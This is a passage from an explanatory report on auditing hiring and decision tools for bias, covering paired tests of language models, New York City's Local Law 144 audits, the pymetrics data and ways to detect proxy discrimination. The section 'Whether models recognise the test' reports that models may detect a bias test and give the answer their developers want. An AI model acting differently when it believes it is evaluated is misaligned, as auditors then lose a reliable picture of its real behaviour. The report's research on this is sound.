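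Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four applications of varying quality, and the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, though the estimates are too uncertain to show that listing order matters more than race or sex. If an auditor always listed the white candidate first, the advantage of being listed first would look like racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing each race equally often in each position and at each level of quality.

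### Whether models recognise the test

Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. Appeals in the transparent sets differed only in the names, while those in the disguised sets also differed in the claimants' circumstances. Lukk balanced names and circumstances across many disguised sets to isolate the effect of race.

When only racially distinctive names differed, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. In the disguised sets, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

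Lukk suggests that models may recognise a bias test and give the answer their developers would want, that the prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, or that an equal split may simply be the right answer to identical appeals. Noise could also account for part of the increase. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. When a model splits the money equally, there are no random differences.

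Vohra and Ravikiran's study helps to separate these explanations. In some of their sets, the applications came from the same racial group and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these candidates, just as they did when only race differed, so the ties aren't specific to race. But when the researchers later asked the models what each request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of set as bias or fairness tests. Both kinds of set combined otherwise identical applications with a recognisable test, so the study can't show which of the two caused the ties.

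The measured rate at which models recognize a bias test depends heavily on how the auditor asks. When the models picked from a list of possible purposes, they chose "bias test" for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised sets as bias tests, and none of the applications they saw one at a time.

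This makes recognition a less likely explanation for results like Gao and colleagues', where the model saw one candidate at a time. Recognition is still possible, because a model's later account of a request may not reflect what influenced its answer.

Realistic detail in the prompt can also affect how much bias a test finds. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which models given realistic hiring context favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Gao and colleagues used much barer prompts, and the largest racial gap they found was a quarter of that.

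### Hiring decisions and salaries

Studies of older models differ even on which groups the models favour. According to Lukk's review, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities in yes-or-no decisions. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured advantaged groups when it rated résumés. An and colleagues (2025) found a preference for women and a penalty for Black men.

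Keita and colleagues also describe a study by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) of three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs. Wilson and Caliskan found that the models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters, and they are poor guides to current models.

Asking the same model several questions is more informative. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo did this with models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which is based on a 2024 thesis. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated her as better qualified. Yet most offered her less money. The pay gap across all industries was under three cents on the dollar.

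Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap, again mostly with older models. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They ran every model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, all five models gave salary estimates that were on average 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

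However, the male and female versions differed not only in name, title and pronouns but also in stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Keita and colleagues therefore combined each identity with each set of descriptions for 300 of the résumés. When DeepSeek acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male identity raised the salary by 1.47% and male-typed descriptions raised it by 1.03%, together accounting for the whole 2.50% gap.

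In this experiment, the descriptions raised salaries in all four models and in both roles. Identity had a clear effect in three models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as the senior expert. Some of the descriptions, such as "business leader", could also indicate relevant experience, so the part of the gap due to the descriptions isn't necessarily bias.

The result of a bias test can depend on which hiring decision the model is asked to make, as two studies of DeepSeek show. In Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter gave higher salaries to applicants with male identities. The studies may have used different versions, but an auditor who tested only one of these decisions could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

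### Dialect and stated race

Dialect can reveal bias that a direct question about race doesn't. Lukk reports that Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models made positive statements about African Americans when asked openly, but had highly negative associations with African American dialect. Training on human feedback appeared to widen the difference. Keita and colleagues note that the dialect also led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. A test that changes only the name can't detect this bias, because both versions use the same dialect. But a dialect test is harder to control, since the auditor has to change the wording without changing the meaning.

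Doctors in the US undertreat pain in minority patients. Young and Matthews predicted that language models would do the same when a name suggested the patient's race, even if the models were careful when the case stated it. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases of their own, and tested most of these configurations on 50 clinician-written cases as well. The predicted bias didn't appear. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant after correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients whose race the case had stated.

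The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. For pain ratings on the clinician-written cases, Young and Matthews could rule out differences of more than a quarter of a point on the 0–10 scale in 237 of 238 comparisons. For opioid decisions, there were nine comparisons out of 238 in which they couldn't rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. In their first study, which had only six cases, differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible.

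Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician-written cases offered a white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for a gap to appear. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity, with the share of answers that gave him the high dose ranging from 6% to 93% across models.

### Chatbot users with different names

A chatbot may also treat its users differently according to their names. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined this possibility because people use chatbots for their own tasks, such as drafting a résumé or finding entertainment, as well as for judging other people. In the full study, Robinson, Gu-Lemberg and colleagues (2024) call fair treatment of the chatbot's users "first-person fairness". They compared replies to users with different names and had another language model check for harmful stereotypes, partly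 to protect users' privacy.

Open-ended replies are harder to compare than hiring decisions because two stories written for different users can differ in many harmless ways, and somebody has to decide which differences are stereotypes. Stereotypes were a particular problem in stories by GPT-3.5-turbo. Human raters agreed less with the rating model about race than about gender, which makes the results on race less certain. OpenAI also included a first-person fairness evaluation in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6.

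### What a null result allows an auditor to say

An auditor who finds no gap can still report the range of gaps consistent with the data. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the 95% interval for the difference between Black and white names ran from −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points. An average gap outside that range is therefore unlikely for the five models tested with those applications and instructions, but the result doesn't show that a hiring product built on one of them is unbiased.

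Changing a model's settings can also change its outputs. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, a rating advantage of 0.075 points for Black names fell to 0.009. Young and Matthews found that turning reasoning on made one DeepSeek model offer opioids less often, whoever the patient was. An auditor should therefore test the configuration the organisation uses, and retest it when the model or prompt changes.

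A null result for names also doesn't rule out discrimination based on dialect or proxies such as an address, because these are the same in both versions of the application.

A small average gap also does not mean that a model treats individuals consistently. With a model as unstable as GPT-6 Luna, a candidate may miss the shortlist by chance. An employer could reduce that risk by averaging several runs before drawing up a shortlist.

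## What audits of hiring tools in use have found

Paired tests show how a model treats invented applicants, but outsiders who want to know how hiring tools treat real ones need records that employers and vendors seldom share. Most of the public evidence comes from a New York City law that makes employers publish some of their figures, and from the vendor pymetrics, which gave researchers four years of its decisions.

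### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before. Under the law, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

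New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The city's rules limit the law to employers that rely on this output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit. An employer also doesn't need one to search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because the law covers only people who have already applied for a specific job.

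The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may commission the audit of its own tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure the tool is audited.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate or, for a tool that gives scores, its scoring rate (the share of the group scoring above the median). The auditor then calculates impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their 14 combinations, up to 23 ratios in all. The law doesn't cover age or disability, requires no significance test and sets no pass mark. The city's guidance says employers don't have to take any specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

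The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and still publish the group's size and rate. In an example in the city's rules, which covers 2,571 applicants in the 14 combinations of sex and race, the only ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is for Native American women, at 0.789. An auditor could omit it because the group has only 17 applicants. The ratio is weak evidence in any case, because one more successful applicant would raise it to 0.90.

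Audits must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. An auditor can pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. The city hasn't defined "statistically significant". Auditors are not allowed to infer race or sex from names and addresses, so an employer that never asked applicants their race or sex may also need test data.

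Employers must post the summary on the employment section of their website, or link to it from there, and keep it up for at least six months after they last use the tool. They must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool, but they don't have to offer another way to apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

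### How many audits exist, and who checks them

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have posted their report where nobody could find it. Still others may have completed an audit but withheld it to avoid legal risk. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is true. Two employers can use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score.

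Employers with poor audit results have a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case could cost far more. If employers withhold poor results for this reason, the published results will be better than those for the tools as a whole. However, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, so some of the missing audits were never needed.

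Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They knew of no public register kept by the city. Of the 25 reports they identified for 2023, only 13 had a 2024 counterpart, and some new reports had replaced the old ones at the same web address.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and concluded that it was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. According to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,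 by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which itself carries out Local Law 144 audits, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The city had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audits.

The department mostly waited for complaints, an unreliable way to find violations when applicants may not know that a tool assessed them. The state's auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

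The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state's auditors had identified.

Timko and Schmidt say enforcement actions were rare during the period. The department has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools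 affect employees.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues' collection runs to November 2024 and contains 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. When they treated the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets included a low ratio. In 41% of those, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's, and the rest showed fewer clear trends.

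In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8, which is compatible with the 53% figure. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being low, 61% of audits would contain at least one. The 53% figure therefore doesn't mean that half the tools have an adverse impact. Some of the low ratios belong to very small groups, and the law doesn't require auditors to test whether chance could explain them.

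Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The city defines the comparison group as the one with the highest rate, so no ratio can exceed 1 under its definition. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If an auditor skips a small group with a rate of 80% and uses a group with a rate of 60% as the comparison, a third group with a rate of 50% gets a ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.63.

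About 16% of the reports relied on test data. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores randomly. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 no matter how the real tool behaves. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses. The law's rules on pooling historical data allow this, but such a report doesn't show how one employer's applicants fared. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which jobs the employer used the tool for.

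Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

### How much missing labels can hide

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits more applicants lacked this information than had it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change the results. Suppose a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members, and another *x* applicants have no label. If all *x* belong to the group, its true selection rate must lie within these bounds:

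$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known members, and another 50 applicants are unlabelled. The group's selection rate would be lowest, at 33% (50 ÷ 150), if all 50 belonged to it and the tool rejected them, and highest, at 67% (100 ÷ 150), if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them. If the most selected group has a rate of 60%, the audit will report an impact ratio of 0.83, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11.

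Even a modest amount of missing data can make a reported ratio uncertain. In the city's example, 250 people, about 9% of the total, have no recorded race or sex. The reported ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but the same calculation gives a range from 0.51 to 1.27.

Of the published ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate bounds, 70% could have been below 0.8. This worst case assigns every unlabelled applicant to a single group. When they instead assumed that unlabelled applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as labelled ones, the share fell to 28%.

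Employers could narrow the bounds without asking anyone's race, because they know which unlabelled applicants the tool selected. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50. The group's selection rate is lowest, at 38% (50 ÷ 130), if all 30 rejected applicants belong to the group and none of the selected ones do. It is highest, at 58% (70 ÷ 120), if only the 20 selected applicants belong to the group. The impact ratio then lies between 0.64 and 0.97. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for unlabelled applicants, but the law requires only a count of them.

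### Adverse impact in pymetrics' decisions

Bommasani and colleagues studied a vendor's decisions directly, using records of about 4.2 million applications submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their agreement with the vendor, pymetrics, let it remove confidential information from the published study, but not change or block the findings.

Applicants to these positions played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant's game results and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count the others as rejected, because a typical position drew about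 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the model hadn't recommended.

No ratio in the pooled figures is below four-fifths. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact in a minority of positions that received a large share of the applications. In the table, a position has adverse impact only if the gap remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

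| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if selected at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

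The affected positions drew more applications than average. This is partly expected, because the method detects a gap of a given size more easily when more people apply. As a result, the share of positions affected understates how often Black applicants encountered a tool with adverse impact. Positions with adverse impact against Black women made up 8.5% of those tested but drew 43.8% of Black women's applications.

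These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. In a study the company paid for, outside researchers had examined seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint meant to do this. A model that passes a check during development can still have adverse impact on the people who later apply.

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask, so Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. With so much missing data, worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. About 120,000 applicants identified as Black and about 2 million gave no race, so the bounds for the Black selection rate would run from 3% to 97%.

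Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low, since they couldn't count Black applicants who didn't report their race and couldn't test positions where too few did. The percentages could be too high or too low, however, if people who reported their race fared differently from those who didn't.

They also couldn't tell whether the models chose good employees, what recruiters did with the recommendations, or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. An adverse impact here is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any employer broke the law. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, where different laws and racial categories may apply.

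### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

Each applicant had a single identification number, so Bommasani and colleagues could follow people from one employer to another. Among applicants to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% among applicants to ten. If every decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 42%, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline based on each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than expected for every number of applications.

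Only 522 applicants sent exactly ten applications, so 4% is about 20 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because almost 36,000 people sent that many.

Impact ratios can't reveal this pattern. Suppose two employers each advance 50 of the same 100 men and 50 of the same 100 women, so the impact ratio is 1 at both. If the employers decide independently, about 25 men and 25 women will be rejected twice. If they use the same model, it will reject the same 50 men and 50 women both times.

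In the pymetrics data, 42 models served more than one company, but few applicants encountered the same model at two employers. A more common cause of repeated rejection may be that different models scored the same stored game results. Models that give similar weight to the same traits tend to reject the same people.

Another possible cause is that some applicants were less suited to the jobs they applied for. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so each was suited to some jobs by the vendor's own standard.

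The researchers also simulated people applying to more positions, but only ones linked by shared applicants to those they had already applied to. A person had to apply to 25 positions for the chance of being rejected from all of them to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed Kline and colleagues' experiment, which sent applications from fictitious people to 108 large firms, and found that repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce. The difference may not be due only to the vendor, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Separate employers who judged ability well would also tend to reject the same people. Without an outside measure of ability, the study can't establish how much of the extra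 repeated rejection came from sharing a vendor.

### What each kind of audit can show

If an auditor had pooled the pymetrics records as Local Law 144 allows, the published summary would have shown ratios of 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, but not that some positions had adverse impact or that the models repeatedly rejected some people. The example in the city's rules appears to pool data from different employers and positions in this way. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require results for each position instead.

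The published audits have advantages. They cover tools from 22 vendors, are supposed to come out every year, and don't depend on a vendor's willingness to work with researchers. The pymetrics study covers one vendor's games, its data end in 2022, and its results may not apply to software that reads résumés. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data, and they suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right of access.

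Gerchick and colleagues recommend several changes that would make the published audits more informative: a public register with permanent copies, a version number for each tool, a clear account of whose data the auditor used, and rates calculated at the cut-offs employers actually use. An applicant or regulator reading a current summary should look first at the source of the data and the number of unlabelled people, because either can make the impact ratios meaningless.

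Neither kind of audit shows why a gap exists. The pymetrics models used game results with no explicit information about race, yet they recommended some racial groups less often than others. To find the cause, an auditor would have to examine what the game results reveal about group membership and which employees each client chose as examples of success.

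## Finding inputs and targets that stand in for a protected characteristic

A gap like the one in pymetrics' recommendations may come from a proxy input, a proxy target or a real difference in something the job requires. An auditor can't tell which from selection rates alone, so they have to examine the model's inputs and target.

### How a gap returns without group data

Suppose that for years a lender has approved 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. The groups are the same size, and within each group approval did not depend on where people lived. But 80% of group A lives in the north of the city, and 80% of group B lives in the south. The lender now trains a model on its past decisions and gives it only one input, the applicant's area.

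The northern applicants are 80% from group A and 20% from group B, so the model learns an approval rate of

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%$$

The same calculation gives 44% for the south. If the model approves new applicants at these rates, group A gets 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44% = 53.6%, and group B gets 46.4%. The gap is 7.2 points, so more than a third of the old 20-point gap has returned even though group membership was not an input to the model.

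If a share *s* of each group lives in its own area, the gap that returns is

$$(2s-1)^2 \times \text{old gap}$$

The factor (2*s* − 1) is squared because the link between area and group has an effect both when the model is trained on the old decisions and when it is applied to new applicants. If *s* is 80%, 36% of the gap returns, and if *s* is 95%, 81% returns, or 16.2 points. Adding inputs can have the same effect as a more segregated city, because an address, a school and a shopping history together may reveal a person's group much more reliably than any of them alone.

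The new gap can be larger than the old one. Lenders often approve everyone above a cut-off instead of approving at the predicted rate. A lender using this model with a cut-off of 50% would approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Group A's approval rate would be 80% and group B's 20%, a gap three times as large as the original.

### Three definitions of a proxy

Most people agree that proxy discrimination is wrong, but they disagree about what it is. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions and finds none that is clearly correct. An auditor has to pick one, because using an input that is correlated with a group and also relevant to the job can be proxy discrimination under one definition but not under another.

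A hypothetical delivery company has 100 male and 100 female drivers. It trains a model to predict which applicants will get good ratings from managers, and two of the inputs are having a heavy-vehicle licence and playing football. Among the current drivers, 80 men and 40 women have the licence, and 80 men and 40 women play football. The table gives the share of drivers with good ratings.

| | With licence | Without licence | Footballers | Others |
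|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Women | 90% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| All drivers | 90% | 30% | 53% | 45% |

The licence and football columns are separate examples that don't describe the same drivers. If applicants resemble the drivers, a model that picks only licence holders and a model that picks only footballers each have an impact ratio of 0.5 for women.

The broadest definition of a proxy is any input correlated with the group, which makes the licence and football equally suspect. But almost everything is correlated with race or sex to some degree. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. Its result is correlated with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell disease. A correlation may also exist in one population but not another, so a product sold in many places may use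 a proxy in one city and not in the next.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) uses a narrower definition, under which a neutral practice that harms a group is proxy discrimination only if it is useful, at least in part, *because* it harms that group. Football meets this condition. Within each sex, footballers get the same ratings as everyone else, so football helps the model only because it correlates with sex. The licence predicts good ratings within each sex, so using it is not proxy discrimination under this definition.

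One example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy based on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy based on race, even if Black customers pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

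This can happen without anyone at the insurer intending it. Prince and Schwarcz argue that it is close to inevitable when the law bars a model from using a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted input captures the same information more directly. If the developers delete the obvious proxies, the model uses less obvious ones instead.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) combines association with causal influence. Its method searches inside a model for any step whose result is strongly associated with the group and also changes the output. A model that relies on the licence or on football makes "proxy use" of sex if the association is strong enough. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable, and only the unacceptable ones count as discrimination. Using the licence would presumably be acceptable because the job requires one.

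Both of the narrower definitions can therefore rule out the licence as a proxy, one with a statistical test and the other with human judgement. They give different results for football if the managers are keen on it and give footballers of either sex better ratings. Football then predicts ratings among men and among women, so to that extent Prince and Schwarcz's definition rules it out as a proxy too. The definition based on human judgement does not, because a person asked whether football matters for driving a van would still say no.

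*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that no technical test can settle what counts as a proxy for race. It points out that American courts have declined to recognise proxy discrimination based on some features highly correlated with race, such as certain hairstyles, and that developers now make similar choices by intuition, with little legal guidance. An auditor still has to choose a definition of a proxy, but can state which one the audit uses.

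### Predicting the group from the inputs

The easiest check is to train a second model to predict group membership from the inputs. In the lending example, it would be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The auditor should use all the inputs together, because some predict group membership only in combination. Tschantz notes that the language people speak at home is a much better sign of immigration once you know which country they live in.

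Proxies are harder to remove from free text than from a table of inputs. Some public employers remove names, gender and nationality from résumés before anyone reads them. In *Beyond the Name* (September 2026), Chen and Xiao tested whether language models could still infer an applicant's ethnic background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a final section on community work, activities and interests, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or to none. Every résumé listed English as the only language, because earlier studies had attributed most of the leakage of ethnic background to the languages applicants listed.

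Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. All nine were right every time when the hints were explicit, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the hints were faint. A test with only explicit hints would not have shown any difference between the models.

But Chen and Xiao caution that being able to recover someone's background doesn't establish that the background affects hiring decisions. When the models scored the same résumés from 0 to 100 against a job description, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points. The yes-or-no decisions were less informative because most models shortlisted everyone.

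A third task appeared to show severe bias. Chen and Xiao gave the models pairs of résumés, one with the final section and one without it, and made them choose one. The selection-rate ratio relative to the Anglo versions was 0.39. The gap disappeared when the models were allowed to declare a tie, and seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. In the forced choices, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

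These résumés were invented, the jobs were all in one city, and the models were all publicly downloadable, so the study can't rule out that a commercial screening tool uses such hints. It does show why a successful prediction of the group calls for further investigation before drawing a conclusion.

### Measuring group information in the output

An auditor can also ask how much the decisions reveal about the group. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes a legal test based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

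$$I=\sum_{g,d} p(g,d)\,\log_2\frac{p(g,d)}{p(g)\,p(d)}$$

Here *g* is the group, *d* is the decision, and *p*(*g*, *d*) is the share of people with that combination. With two groups of equal size, the result runs from 0 bits, when the decision is statistically independent of the group, to 1 bit, when the group can always be inferred from the decision. In Swisher's example, a tool recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which comes to 0.278 bits. Swisher suggests that a result above a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits could create a presumption of proxy discrimination.

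This approach is attractive because nobody has to find the proxy among hundreds of inputs. However, a ceiling of 0.1 bits of mutual information between group and selection would be very lenient. Two equally sized groups with selection rates of 68% and 32% would fall just under it, although their impact ratio is only 0.47. Rates of 50% and 40%, which are borderline under the four-fifths rule, give 0.007 bits.

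The measure also doesn't show the source of a disparity. Picking only licence holders and picking only footballers both give 0.12 bits, so they would both be presumed discriminatory until the company justified them. It also misses proxies whose effects cancel out. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its use of race by also offering loans to people who show little interest in one. The bank could make offers to interested people in white areas and to uninterested people in Black areas. If half of each group is interested, the offer rates are equal and the mutual information is zero, although the bank has used ZIP codes to give Black customers offers they don't want.

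Datta and colleagues' method for catching this requires the model's code. For each step in the model, their software measures how strongly the step's result is associated with the group and how often the final decision would change if that result came from a random other person. They tried it on a standard dataset of American incomes, imagining a bank that approves loans for people with high predicted incomes. They removed gender before training, but the most influential step used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

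The software worked on fairly simple models such as decision trees. It could miss a large number of weak proxies that were influential only in combination, which is a serious limitation for neural networks. It was also designed on the assumption that developers weren't trying to evade it.

### Removing, shuffling and changing inputs

An auditor who suspects one input can test the model without it by shuffling its values among applicants, replacing each value with the average, or deleting the input and retraining the model. In the lending example, shuffling the areas gives everyone a random area, and the 7.2-point gap between the groups disappears.

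Suppose the model is also given each applicant's school, everyone went to school in their own area, and the model relies equally on the two inputs. Shuffling the areas removes only half the gap, leaving 3.6 points. Deleting area and retraining the model removes none of the gap, because the school provides the same information. An auditor who deleted each input separately would find that neither made any difference, so inputs that carry similar information have to be tested together.

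Shuffling an input tests how the existing model uses it, while retraining without the input tests what the developers would get if they banned it. Neither experiment distinguishes a proxy from a legitimate requirement such as a driving licence, because shuffling the licences would also narrow the gap between men and women.

A counterfactual change applies the same idea to one person. Moving an applicant from the south to the north raises the predicted approval rate from 44% to 56%, so area clearly influences the model. But the size of the change doesn't show whether an input is a proxy. Acquiring a licence raises a driver's predicted chance of a good rating by 60 points, while taking up football raises it by about 8. Changing the applicant's race or sex doesn't help identify a proxy either if the model never receives that information.

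The auditor must also decide what else should change. Someone who had grown up in the north would have gone to a different school. If the model uses only the school, changing the area alone has no effect, even though area affects the result through the school. Changing one input alone can also show an effect that no real applicant would experience. This happens if the model adds points for one input and subtracts the same number for another that always changes with it. Changing related inputs together avoids both mistakes, but the auditor must then be able to defend an account of what causes what.

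### Controlling for the group

Prince and Schwarcz's definition implies a test, in which the auditor retrains the model with group membership as an extra input and checks whether the suspect input still predicts anything. When the driver's sex is added, the advantage of footballers falls from 8 points to zero, while the advantage of licence holders stays at 60.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a similar example from lending. A bank can't refuse loans because of marital status, so its model uses changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, which together predict defaults perfectly. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both lose all their predictive power, because they were only signs of divorce. Fagan concludes that a bank should drop such proxies if the model is just as accurate without them. Cases where dropping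 them reduces accuracy are harder.

This is the most direct test of where an input's predictive power comes from, but the result can depend on the type of model. Tschantz describes two inputs that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common method that spreads weight over related inputs, gives either input a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when both are present. Each input therefore looks like a partial proxy for the other, and you need knowledge of the subject to tell which one is the proxy. Lasso regression, another common method, may drop one of them more or less arbitrarily.

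The test also requires group labels. If the auditor inferred them from names and addresses, errors in the labels weaken the control for group membership, so part of a proxy's predictive power remains and looks legitimate.

### Separating direct effects from proxy effects

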